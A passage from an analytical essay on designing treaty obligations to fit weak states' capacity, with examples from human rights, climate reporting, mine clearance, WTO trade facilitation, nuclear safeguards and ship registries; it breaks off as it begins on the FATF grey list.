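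A duty is also more likely to build capacity if people in the country want what it requires. Patients, doctors and journalists have reasons to ask why a government missed an epidemic, and women's organisations have used treaty reviews to press for new laws. But few voters will ever demand better controls on exports of centrifuge parts, so most of the pressure to comply with Resolution 1540 has to come from abroad, and the capacity may disappear when foreign governments lose interest.

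Finally, the next step has to be within reach. Suppose the capacity costs 24 and the government can spend 8 a year. It can build the capacity in three years if what it buys in the first year lasts until the third. But if it trains laboratory technicians in the first year and can't afford a laboratory until the third, the technicians may leave, and it will have to train new ones.

An American rule on minerals from the Congo shows how useful an achievable next step can be, although it applied to companies rather than states. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies to disclose whether certain minerals came from mines that armed groups controlled. Creamer and Simmons recount that the early reports were nearly useless because most companies said they couldn't find out. Some then began to trace their supplies, companies along the supply chain started working together, and outside auditors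 learned to certify sources as conflict-free. These companies could pay for the work and learn from one another, and each could begin by questioning its own suppliers. A health ministry with two trained epidemiologists and no laboratory is much further from having the capacity it needs.

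## How can obligations be fitted to what states can do?

A treaty with capability-based design makes each party's obligations depend on what that party can do, so that a weak state can manage the next step. Such treaties differ mainly in whether a supervisory committee, the state itself or the other parties decide how much each state can do. Some treaties avoid judging states individually. The Montreal Protocol gave most developing countries the same grace period, and other treaties base obligations on a fixed list of countries or the amount of a regulated activity. Courts make a similar allowance for a state's capacity after the event when they apply due diligence.

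### A standard that depends on resources

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) covers rights to health, education, housing and work. A poor state can't provide all of these at once, so Article 2(1) requires each party to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards achieving the rights over time. Lawyers call this progressive realisation. The duty grows as the state gets richer, without any amendment to the treaty.

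In 1990 the UN committee that supervises the covenant explained in its General Comment 3 that some duties apply at once despite the clause. A state may not discriminate, must start taking steps soon after joining, and must justify any deliberate step backwards. The committee also held that every state has a minimum core of duties, which includes ensuring basic food, primary health care, shelter and elementary education. If many people lack these, the committee presumes that the state is in breach. The state can rebut this by showing that it made every effort to use its resources to meet these core duties first.

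Suppose a government has 70 to spend on health, a network of basic clinics costs 80, and a teaching hospital costs 40. If it spends all 70 on clinics, some villages will have none, but it can credibly tell the committee that it lacked the money. If it builds the hospital and leaves 30 for clinics, it will have trouble blaming the shortage of clinics on poverty. Under the clause, the committee therefore considers what a state did with its means as well as what it achieved.

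The committee has not been consistent about this. In a 2000 comment on the right to health, it wrote that no circumstances can justify failing to meet core obligations. On that view, the first government is in breach even though it could have done nothing more, which is the kind of demand Fuller objected to. The 1990 version fits capability-based design much better.

Both versions require someone to judge what resources a state has available. A government could often have freed up more money by raising taxes or buying fewer weapons, but a committee in Geneva can't easily tell how much. Courts have the same problem. In a 2000 housing case under a similarly worded right in the national constitution, South Africa's Constitutional Court declined to define a minimum core because it lacked the necessary information. It asked instead whether the government's housing programme was reasonable, and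 found that the programme wasn't, because it did nothing for people in desperate need.

### Flexibility that a state chooses for itself

The Paris Agreement leaves this judgment to the state. Parties must report every two years on their emissions and on their progress with their climate plans. The detailed rules, which governments adopted in 2018, let developing countries meet a lighter version of certain requirements if their limited capacity makes this necessary. For example, parties ordinarily report on seven greenhouse gases, but a country that uses this flexibility can report on three, plus any others that its climate plan covers. It must name the requirement it is relaxing, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will improve. The report's expert reviewers may not question whether the country needed the flexibility.

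The least developed countries and small island states have even more freedom and may submit most of this information at their discretion, according to the UN climate secretariat's page *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. By late June 2025 the secretariat had received 103, from a little over half of the parties. Developing countries had sent 67 of them, including 15 from the least developed countries and small islands (count quoted in Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62*, 2025). The next reports are due by 31 December 2026.

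According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, 47 of the 66 developing countries that reported used at least one flexibility provision, mostly for the coverage of their emissions inventories and for projections. The other 19 used none, although the provisions were available, perhaps because using them would have meant admitting a weakness in public. The stakes are also low, since a country saves little money by omitting four gases from its inventory.

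The flexibility mainly helps countries that can already produce a report. The Transparency Partnership's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Report* (2025) describes difficulties in collecting and reporting the data despite the flexibility provisions. A shorter list of gases does little for a ministry that has nobody to compile an inventory. After reporting, countries also present their results to other governments, which at least gives them a chance to learn how others filled the same gaps. A record 37 countries did so in June 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026).

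### A deadline that other states can extend

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines gives each party ten years to clear all the mined land under its control. A state that can't finish may ask the other parties for up to ten more years, and may ask again later. It must explain the delay and describe the work it has done, the money and equipment it has, and how the remaining mines affect people. A committee of member states analyses the request, and a meeting of all the parties decides.

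These requests are common. In January 2025 the committee wrote to 14 states that had deadlines in 2025 or 2026 and had to ask for more time (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). That December, 12 states presented requests at a meeting in Geneva.

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) shows what a state is asked to do in return for more time. Angola received five more years, until the end of 2030. The parties recorded that it had missed the date it had committed to, but that it now knew much better which land was still mined. They asked it to report every April on the land it had surveyed and cleared, and to submit a new plan by April 2028 with a list of every suspected area, yearly targets and a detailed budget. They judged the existing plan workable, as long as the state budget and foreign donors kept paying for it.

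Burkina Faso had told the other parties that it had no mined areas, but then discovered new ones, including some with improvised mines. It asked only for the time it needed to find out how much land was affected, and received an extension to the end of 2028. A short extension makes sense here because no one could yet write a credible plan for clearance.

The extension of Argentina's mine-clearance deadline to March 2029 has little to do with capacity. Argentina says it can't clear the Falkland Islands because it doesn't control them. Britain holds the islands and says they are already free of mines. The extension won't give Argentina control, but it keeps Argentina from missing a deadline while the two governments disagree about whose territory the islands are.

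The procedure requires a state to produce evidence that others can check against its earlier promises, which the Paris Agreement does not require of a country that claims flexibility. But extensions may become routine. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* reports that Cambodia, too, now has until the end of 2030. The parties have little reason to refuse, because a refusal would put the state in breach and would not clear any mines. States can finish clearing their land, however, as Oman announced at the same meeting that it had done. Extensions suit a task like this better than a continuing duty such as inspecting ports.

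### The Trade Facilitation Agreement

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, combines several of these methods. Its first twelve articles list measures to speed goods through customs, such as publishing the rules, letting traders file documents before a ship arrives, and coordinating the agencies at a border. Developed countries had to carry out all of them at once. Under the treaty text, in the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, every other member sorts the provisions into three categories:

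- Category A is for provisions that the country will carry out when the agreement takes effect, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries.
- Category B is for provisions that it can carry out without help but needs more time for. It sets the date itself.
- Category C is for provisions that need both time and outside assistance. It sets this date too, after it has looked for donors.

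No other member has to approve the choice. The agreement also sets out a general principle that a country that still lacks the capacity to carry out a provision need not do so until it has that capacity.

This could have let states postpone their duties forever, so the agreement sets deadlines for making commitments. A least developed country had until February 2018 to list its Category C provisions and until February 2019 to say what help it needed. It then had two years to report its arrangements with donors, and another 18 months, until August 2022, to set definitive dates for carrying out the provisions. A country could ask for longer if donors were slow. If it neither asked for more time nor set a date, it had to carry out the provision within a year.

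A developing country that expects to miss the date it set for itself must warn the WTO's Committee on Trade Facilitation at least 120 days ahead, or 90 days if it is a least developed country. Least developed countries can then take up to three more years, and other developing countries up to 18 months, without permission. Longer or repeated extensions need the committee's approval. A country can also move a provision from Category B to Category C if it discovers that it needs help.

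A country decides at the start what it can do. If the extensions run out and it still can't perform a Category C provision, it notifies the committee, which has 60 days to set up a group of five independent experts. The group examines the country's self-assessment and makes a recommendation within 120 days.

No member can bring a dispute against the country over the provision while the experts are working. For a least developed country, this protection lasts until the committee decides what to do or until 24 months after it first considers the recommendation, whichever is earlier. Once such a country starts to implement a Category B or C provision, it has eight more years before any member can bring a dispute over poor implementation. A customs service can therefore admit that its new system doesn't work without inviting a case, which removes one reason to hide a failure.

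A Category C duty depends on assistance, but donors agree only to facilitate that assistance "on mutually agreed terms". No particular donor owes it to any particular country.

### From notification to performance in Niger

Under Article 7.4 of the agreement, on risk management, customs services are to concentrate their checks on risky consignments and release the others quickly. This requires records of past shipments, staff who can analyse them, and inspectors who choose which trucks to open based on that analysis rather than their own preference.

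Niger, one of the least developed countries, received a grant for this provision from the WTO's assistance fund, which suggests that it had put the provision in Category C. If so, it had to list the provision in 2018 and say a year later what help it needed. Help was available for writing this request, but by the February 2019 deadline only three of the WTO's 36 least developed members had specified the support they needed, according to the Enhanced Integrated Framework (2019), a programme that helps such countries with trade.

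The Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the fund approved Niger's grant in September 2025 for a project due to run in 2026. The agreement had by then been in effect for more than eight years. Niger spoke to the committee about risk management that October, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026). So Niger is probably receiving assistance but not yet fully performing the provision. If it begins to perform the provision in 2027, other members can't bring a dispute about it before 2035.

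Niger applied before the fund ran out of money for new grants. Donors have given the fund nothing for four years, and it expects more countries to ask for extensions now that it can't offer new grants. Since 2019 it has helped 51 developing countries, including 21 least developed countries, look for other donors. Only 12, two of them least developed countries, found partners for some or all of what they needed. The fund can't tell whether those arrangements led to any projects.

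### How much have members carried out?

The WTO finished its second review of the agreement on 4 December 2026. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) puts the overall rate of implementation commitments at 89.6 percent, compared with 71.6 percent at the end of 2021. For the least developed countries it rose from 34.2 to 72.3 percent. The WTO's *Implementation commitments dashboard* gives slightly earlier figures, for June 2026, along with the rates that members' own dates imply for later years:

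| Members | June 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 89.2% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Developing countries, without the least developed | 91.9% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Least developed countries | 71.5% | 79.6% | 87.3% |

Some of the dates are far away. The WTO's database lists one least developed country with a rate of 46.2 percent and Category C dates as late as December 2035.

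These figures come only from what members notify, so they are weak evidence that self-set dates work. A provision counts toward the rate once the date its country chose has arrived, and nobody has to check at the border whether it is being applied. The rate therefore rises as those dates pass, unless governments ask for more time.

Assessments in 26 developing countries found less progress than the countries had notified. *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, compares these assessments with the published rates. The level of implementation differed for 89 percent of commitments, and in 77 percent of cases the country had done less than it had notified. If the 77 percent refers only to the commitments that differed, countries had done less than they notified on about 69 percent of all commitments, which is still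 a majority.

This is a bit surprising, because the agreement lets a government choose a later date and protects it from disputes. Perhaps ministers want to look like reformers, or nobody in a small trade ministry remembers to ask for an extension. Partial implementation could also explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, letting a state set its own duties evidently doesn't guarantee that it will report on them honestly.

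According to the same review, members have carried out 159 measures ahead of schedule, and 13 developing countries have carried out 41 Category C measures with their own money. Some of those 13 may have found the funds after donors failed to provide them. Others may have had the means all along and put the measures in Category C hoping that someone else would pay. The agreement allows for that, and the harm seems tolerable when a delay means slower border crossings.

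It would be hard to show that the design caused the progress, since no comparable customs treaty sets a single deadline for everyone. The nearest comparison is with countries that joined the WTO on negotiated timetables. Nepal, for example, missed its deadline for most of the laws it had promised. Under an agreement like this one, Nepal could have set later dates or asked for help before it fell behind, though it might not have passed the laws any sooner.

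### Breadth and depth

Of the WTO's 166 members, 162 have joined the Trade Facilitation Agreement. Political scientists have long worried that a treaty with so many parties must be shallow, because the least willing party limits what everyone does.

Suppose three countries would agree to cut a pollutant by at most 10, 8 and 2 units. If a treaty has to set one figure that all of them accept, the figure is 2 and the total cut is 6. If the first two countries make a treaty without the third, they can each cut 8, and the total rises to 16.

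Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used this kind of reasoning in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) to argue that the states most committed to cooperation should start alone and admit others as they come to want more cooperation. Members decide together how demanding a treaty should become, so reluctant founders can hold it back for years, whereas a reluctant state that joins later has to accept what the founders have already agreed. In the example, the third country might join once it was willing to cut by 7, and the treaty would lose little depth by admitting it.

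In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Gilligan questioned the models' assumption that every party must do the same thing, which produces the trade-off. If the three countries can promise different amounts, they cut by 10, 8 and 2, for a total of 20. Including the third country then adds 2 to the total without reducing the other two countries' cuts.

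This is a strong argument for capability-based design, but it depends on the countries' promises being independent. If factories can move to the third country to escape the stricter limits, the first two may no longer be willing to cut by 10 and 8. The argument also assumes that contributions add up, which is true for many pollutants but not when the worst performer determines the result, as when smugglers need only one unguarded port. In that case, a light duty for the weakest state can undo what the others achieve under heavier ones.

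Both models also describe what states want rather than what they can do, so they don't distinguish a state that wants to cut by 8 but has the staff to cut by only 2 from a reluctant one. Waiting outside the treaty may suit the reluctant state, whose preferences could change. It helps the state that lacks staff much less, unless the founders are willing to train people in a country that hasn't joined. For such states, a lighter duty inside the treaty seems better, provided that it comes with help and increases once the state can do more.

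### Insolvency for overloaded states

Each of these treaties adjusts only its own duties, which does little to help an overloaded state, such as the one whose ministry has 20 officials to handle three treaties.

Davis and Kingsbury suggest learning from insolvency law. When a firm can't pay its debts, a court can stop the creditors from pressing their claims separately, decide which come first, and reduce or postpone the rest. Some countries have similar procedures for towns. Nobody can wind up a state, but its duties might be rearranged in much the same way. They describe five methods, of which treaty-makers would build the first two in from the start:

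- Flexible duties ask only for what is reasonable given a state's abilities, such as whatever data it can manage to collect. Capable states may use the same loose wording to do less.
- Contingent duties change with events. A treaty might require a lot in normal times, nothing during a severe conflict and a little just afterwards. Negotiators have to foresee these situations, and different treaties may define them differently.
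- A state may change its own duties when circumstances change, as some investment treaties allow for measures that a government considers essential to its security. Outsiders may then rely on a promise without noticing how easily the state can alter it.
- The parties may agree on a change. But the people a duty protects, such as investors or trafficking victims, may have no seat at the table, and one government can hold out for a better deal. Some bond contracts let a large majority of lenders bind the rest, which treaties could copy.
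- A third party may approve the change. The UN Security Council did this for Iraq's debts in 2003, when it suspended creditors' rights. The referee needs expertise, neutrality and some power over the state, and few bodies have all of these.

Under this classification, Article 2(1) of the Covenant creates a contingent duty. Reporting under the Paris Agreement comes close to letting a state change its own duties, while extensions to mine-clearance deadlines are made by agreement. The Trade Facilitation Agreement uses a mixture of these approaches.

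The overloaded state would save money, officials and its leaders' attention, and would have less reason to set up agencies that exist only on paper. Davis and Kingsbury think this holds even when donors pay for compliance. The donor's money might do more good elsewhere, and foreigners who draft a law usually leave before anyone has to enforce it. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, in effect wrote some fragile states' reports on children's rights. It hoped to build local support for the treaty, but such a report doesn't show that the government can write the next one.

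The other parties could gain too. If the supervisors of all three treaties press the ministry equally hard, it may spread its officials too thinly to comply with any of them. A referee could tell it to carry out two treaties now and the third in five years, while it trains ten more people. The beneficiaries of the third treaty would have to wait, but otherwise they would have had nothing. Creditors gain from patience in the same way when a firm is temporarily short of cash.

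One objection is that adjustment harms the people whom the duty protects. Davis and Kingsbury answer that some of them will consent, and that others will be better off as a group, as in the example. Where neither is true, they accept that somebody loses and argue that the benefits to the state's population may outweigh the loss. This argument is harder to defend when the loser is a trafficking victim than when it is a bank. Davis and Kingsbury also reject the view that a promise binds regardless of the consequences, because an overloaded state will break some promise anyway and the only choice is which one.

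Investors and others may also stop relying on promises that a referee can change, and a fragile state badly needs investment. The referee should therefore be careful about changing duties whose whole purpose is to be relied on.

Governments might abuse the procedure as well. A state could hide how weak it is when it signs, then exaggerate its weakness later to win relief. It would also have less reason to avoid duties it can't meet, or to prepare for bad years. Davis and Kingsbury suggest punishing the leaders who behaved badly while still helping the country, for example by making relief conditional on the departure of certain officials or, in the extreme case, the whole government. They admit that this could damage sovereignty and the quality of government. Removing officials also looks self-defeating in a country that has few experienced ones, unless the people who leave are the ones who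 stole the money.

Their best reply is probably to point to current practice, in which supervisors mostly tolerate breaches by fragile states without saying so, while occasional bursts of pressure send officials from one task to another. Some adjustments are already made openly. For example, the US State Department, which ranks countries by how well they fight human trafficking, left Liberia out of its rankings from 2004 to 2006 and later ranked it again. But that relieved Liberia of only one source of pressure.

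A referee for all of a state's duties would need far more authority. Davis and Kingsbury mention the group of governments and organisations that oversaw Liberia's public finances after the war and placed foreign experts in government agencies with the power to co-sign decisions. They also mention a national commission with foreign members, like the one that set priorities for rebuilding Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Either body could rank a state's duties sensibly, but it could not stop an investment tribunal, a foreign court or a government that disagreed from insisting on its own claim. A bankruptcy court, by contrast, can bind every creditor within its jurisdiction.

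More modestly, they also suggest that international institutions estimate the burden of a new duty before urging a fragile state to accept it. This would do little for a state that is already overloaded, but it requires no referee and no change to existing treaties.

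## When should a lighter obligation become a full one?

Graduation is the move from a lighter duty to the full one as a state's capacity grows. Treaties have often handled it badly, and some let countries keep concessions they no longer need. Lighter duties can also attract risky business to the countries that supervise it least, and can give governments a reason to keep their capacity low.

### Kyoto's fixed list

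The UN climate convention of 1992 listed the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, together with Russia and much of eastern Europe. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave emissions targets only to countries on this list, and to nearly all of them. Their combined emissions in 2008–2012 were supposed to average about 5 percent less than in 1990.

The division suited most countries in 1992, when China's income per head was a few hundred dollars a year. But it already gave lighter obligations to Singapore and Kuwait, which were rich. South Korea still had no target after it joined the OECD in 1996. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, before the first targets applied.

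The Kyoto Protocol had no rule giving a country a target once it became richer. A new target required an amendment and the written consent of the country concerned. Belarus asked for a target, partly because it hoped to sell spare emission allowances, and the other parties approved one in 2006, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

The list of countries with binding targets also made the Kyoto Protocol less acceptable to the United States, which could have complied. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also scheduling commitments for developing ones. The United States never ratified the protocol. The cost of meeting the US target probably mattered too, so a rule for moving developing countries to full obligations might not have changed the result.

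Defenders of the list point out that rich countries had caused most past emissions and that the average American still emitted far more than the average Chinese person. This is a good argument for giving China a lighter duty in 1997, but not for omitting a rule on when that duty should grow.

### Self-declared status at the WTO

WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. The WTO agreements contain no legal definition of the term, according to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. About 150 provisions give developing countries special rights or help, such as longer deadlines (The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*).

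In 2019 the United States proposed that a member should lose special treatment in new negotiations if it belonged to the OECD or was applying to join, belonged to the G20 group of large economies, had a high income by the World Bank's definition, or accounted for at least 0.5 percent of world trade in goods. India would have lost special treatment because of its size, although its income per head was low. Members did not agree to the proposal, but that year Brazil and South Korea gave up special treatment in future talks. Brazil did so in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD, and South Korea did so under pressure from Washington.

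China did something similar on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang said it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations (Xinhua, *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations*, 2025). This removed a point of contention with the United States that had held up agreement on WTO reform (Fortune, 2025). But China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the special provisions in its accession terms (Kanth, *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*, 2025). Since the WTO completes few new agreements, China has probably given up little so far.

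These cases show that states sometimes graduate voluntarily when keeping a concession brings diplomatic pressure. Relying on voluntary graduation works better for large trading countries, which other states have a reason to press, than for small rich countries that attract little attention.

### The extensions of TRIPS

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and requires members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. The least developed countries originally had 11 years, until 2006, to apply most of it. WTO members have extended this deadline to 2013, then 2021, and then July 2034, which makes the grace period more than 39 years long. A separate extension for medicines runs until 2033.

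Governments have little reason to prepare for a deadline that is always extended. The 2005 extension forbade these countries to weaken the protection they already had, but in the 2013 extension they only expressed their determination to preserve their progress.

Still, there is a good case for the extensions. Protecting patents takes examiners, judges and customs officers, whom a poor country may need elsewhere. Most of the benefit would go to foreigners, because firms in the least developed countries own few patents. Foreign owners lose little from the extensions, since these countries buy only a small share of the world's patented goods. Countries that are now rich copied foreign work at a similar stage of development. The United States, for example, did not protect foreign authors' copyrights until 1891. Bangladesh used its exemption to build an industry that makes cheap versions of medicines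 still under patent elsewhere.

The exemption also ends when a country leaves the UN's list of least developed countries. Unlike Kyoto's list, this one changes. A UN committee reviews it every three years, using income per head, health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. Eight countries had left it by the end of 2024.

In 2012 the least developed countries asked for an exemption that would last as long as the UN classified them as least developed. Richer members insisted on an end date. An open-ended exemption seems more honest than a deadline that nobody expects to apply, although a deadline does at least make members discuss the exemption again.

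### Small quantities of nuclear material

A state's nuclear safeguards duties depend on what it has on its territory. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to make them. The full procedures would be a lot of work for a country whose only uranium is the shielding in some hospital equipment, so the IAEA offers such countries a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) says that such a country might have only two people mainly responsible for safeguards, possibly alongside other jobs.

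To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a reactor or other nuclear facility. It must also stay below several limits, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight. If w is its weight and e the share that is the fissile isotope, the amount that counts is

- w × e, if e is 20 percent or more
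- w × 5e², if e is lower.

A state reaches the 1-kilogram limit with 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, or with 125 kilograms enriched to 4 percent, roughly the level used in nuclear power stations.

Under the original protocol, which dates from 1974, a state still had to keep track of its nuclear material, report imports and exports every year, and send the IAEA the design of any new facility at least 180 days before putting nuclear material in it. But it did not have to give the IAEA an initial report on its material, and the IAEA could not carry out inspections. The IAEA therefore had no reliable way to check that a state qualified for the protocol.

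Saudi Arabia signed one in June 2005, three days into a meeting at which the IAEA's board was discussing these weaknesses. Kerr, in *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*, reports that the IAEA was then investigating several countries, including Saudi Arabia, as possible customers of A. Q. Khan's network, but had found no evidence of secret Saudi nuclear work. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, preferred to stop offering the protocols and ask existing holders to give theirs up.

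The board decided that September to keep the protocols but revise them. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2006), a state with an existing or planned facility no longer qualifies for one. States that still qualify must submit an initial report, tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build a facility, and allow inspections.

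Each existing holder had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters, and some took a long time. Benin received the IAEA's letter in December 2005 and amended its protocol in September 2019 (IAEA, *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols*, 2023). According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the change requires agreement among government bodies that may not otherwise work together, and it often depends on one official or small group that understands safeguards and does most of the work. A long delay therefore need not mean that a government has something to hide.

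On 30 June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether those 13 are keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use. This may embarrass a few governments into amending their protocols, but it also means that, 20 years after the board identified the problem, nobody can vouch for these countries.

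Saudi Arabia kept the original protocol while an Argentine company worked on a research reactor there. The protocol allowed this because the reactor had no fuel. Under the revised protocol, Saudi Arabia would have lost its exemption when it decided to build the reactor. The Arms Control Association (2026) says the Saudi government was slow to change its protocol despite repeated requests from the IAEA. The government announced in September 2023 that it would accept full safeguards (Al Arabiya, *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities*, 2023), formally requested the change in July 2024 (VOA), and gave up the protocol that year.

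The reactor was complete by September 2026 but still had no fuel, so the safeguards were in place in time. However, the original protocol guaranteed only about six months' warning before fuel arrived, even though states usually decide to build a reactor years earlier.

Even full safeguards leave gaps. Ordinary inspections cover places that contain nuclear material, while the Additional Protocol, a further agreement, also covers places such as centrifuge workshops. Saudi Arabia has not adopted the protocol. The nuclear cooperation agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 does not require it to adopt the protocol, although it could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium.

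The 2005 revision suggests that a lighter obligation can be safe if a state must give notice when it decides to expand its activities and inspectors can check on it in the meantime. Meeting these conditions doesn't require much capacity. Timor-Leste, which had struggled to write its own criminal code, brought both the revised protocol and the Additional Protocol into force in 2024.

### Flags of convenience

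Light duties can also attract activity from elsewhere. Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and must make sure the ship meets international rules on safety and pollution. An open registry accepts ships from owners in almost any country. The owner typically sets up a company to hold the ship, pays a registration fee and an annual charge based on the ship's size, and hires a crew from any country. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state but doesn't define one.

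Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping by tonnage. A registry that enforces the rules strictly risks losing fee-paying shipowners to laxer registries. The Seabed Disputes Chamber feared similar competition among states that sponsor seabed mining.

An American company runs Liberia's ship registry from Virginia and kept it going during the country's civil wars. European inspectors have for years rated the Liberian flag among the better ones, even though the government had trouble finding prosecutors for its own courts. A weak state can evidently hire capacity from abroad when the activity brings in enough money to pay for it. It also helps that shipowners want a flag that won't get their ships delayed in port.

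They worry about delays because of port state control, in which countries inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate these inspections in the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner fixes it, and the group can ban a ship that inspectors repeatedly detain. A ship gets no better treatment if its flag state hasn't joined the relevant treaty, so its owner gains little by choosing such a flag.

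In recent years, about 4 percent of the group's inspections have ended in detention. The group has long used three years of results to rate each flag, with ships from badly rated flags facing more inspections. For much of that time it took 7 percent as the normal detention rate and allowed for chance. With N inspections, a flag went on the blacklist if its detentions exceeded

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

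A flag with N inspections went on the white list if it had fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N) detentions. Flags on neither the white list nor the blacklist were grey. With 100 inspections, a flag was blacklisted if it had at least 12 detentions and went on the white list if it had at most 2. With 1,000 inspections, the cutoffs were 84 for the blacklist and 56 for the white list, so the grey range was much narrower as a share of inspections. Cameroon, Comoros, Tanzania and Togo have been on the blacklist in recent years.

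The World Bank's governance scores can't reliably separate many pairs of countries, which would be a problem for any treaty that used them. The grey range deals with this, because a few unlucky inspections don't put a small registry on the blacklist. The test also uses the condition of ships, which is harder to fake than a maritime law.

Port inspections make up for weak flag states only if ships need to visit ports with capable inspectors. Many tankers that carry Russian or Iranian oil in defiance of sanctions avoid European ports, and some change flags repeatedly or claim a flag they have no right to fly. Port inspections also work best for defects still visible when the ship arrives, such as a broken lifeboat or a missing ballast tank.

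### Reasons to stay weak

Davis and Kingsbury worried that relief from obligations would leave governments with less reason to prepare for bad years. A lighter duty may similarly give them less reason to build capacity. Suppose the light duty costs a state 2 a year and the full duty, which starts when its inspectorate has 50 staff, costs 10. Hiring the fiftieth inspector then costs the state 8 a year on top of the salary, so it may stop at 49. Some French companies stay at 49 employees because several legal duties begin at 50.

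The treaty could instead raise the cost of the duty by 0.2 for every inspector after the tenth. The cost would still reach 10 at 50 inspectors, but no single hire would cause a sudden jump. The state would still have a disincentive to hire, because each new inspector would add to the cost.

Governments are unlikely to hold back growth just to keep a concession, since growth is worth far more to them. They are more likely to ask for extra time when their country is due to leave the UN's list of least developed countries. Samoa, for example, got a delay after a tsunami in 2009 and left the list in 2014.

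The objection is stronger for skills that have little use outside the treaty, such as measuring a controlled chemical. A government might well avoid training people to do this if it would then owe more. A fixed date avoids the problem, because the full duty takes effect whether or not the government has trained anyone.

### Choosing a trigger

A treaty can impose the full obligation on a set date, or when a state's income, capacity, activity or danger to others reaches a set level. These triggers differ in how easily other parties can measure them and how easily a state can manipulate them.

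| Trigger | Ease of measurement | How a state could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Very easy | Ask for repeated extensions |
| Income per head | Fairly easy, but unreliable where statistics are poor | Underreport national income |
| Audited capacity | Slow and expensive, and assessors may disagree | Leave the audited office short of staff |
| Hosted activity | Easy if the activity is large or visible, hard if it is small or secret | Hide the activity or split it into units below the threshold |
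| Risk to others | Very hard, because it depends on forecasts | Withhold data or dispute the forecast |

The trigger that is easiest to measure may have little to do with capacity. A fixed date applies whether or not a state is ready, which is why so many states missed the 2012 deadline in the International Health Regulations. Income is only a rough guide to capacity. Equatorial Guinea left the list of least developed countries in 2017 because oil had given it a high average income, although it still fell short on health and education.

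Audits measure capacity more directly, but a government has a reason to do badly on one if a good result would increase its obligations. Audits are probably more useful for deciding what help a state needs. A government would still have a reason to exaggerate its weakness, but other states would lose only some money if they believed the exaggeration.

When a breach could hurt other countries, the best trigger for the full obligation seems to be the activity a state hosts, such as a large plant. A government can usually choose whether to license such a plant, so it can avoid the full obligation by refusing. The treaty must set the threshold low enough that activity below it is safe, and inspectors must be able to look for hidden activity.

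The parties' real concern in such cases is risk to others, but they don't have to estimate it separately for every state. The IAEA's formula for enriched uranium incorporates a judgement about danger, but using it requires only the material's weight and enrichment. Experts can debate the formula when they write it, and inspectors can then apply it in each country without reopening the debate.

A treaty also has to settle what happens if the parties can't agree that a state has reached the trigger. Under Kyoto, a country without a target stayed without one if there was no agreement, so it could avoid a target by withholding consent. Under the revised small quantities protocol, a state that decides to build a reactor loses its exemption without having to consent again. Where a mistake could endanger other countries, the full duty should probably apply while the parties argue.

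## What have sanctions and assistance achieved with states of low capacity?

Three regimes have dealt for decades with states that lack the capacity to meet their obligations. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies mainly on pressure to make countries control money laundering. The Montreal Protocol gives poor countries time and money to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Aviation regulators ban airlines whose home countries supervise them badly, and also help those countries train inspectors.

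### Money laundering and the grey list

More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the FATF's 40 recommendations. Experts from other countries evaluate each one and give two sets of marks. The first covers its laws and the second covers results, under 11 headings such as supervising banks and prosecuting launderers. The FATF puts a country under review if any of these is true:

- Its laws fall well short on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations.
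- They fall well short on at least three of six especially important recommendations.
- Its results are low or moderate under at least nine headings, and low under at least two of those.
- Its results are low under at least six headings.

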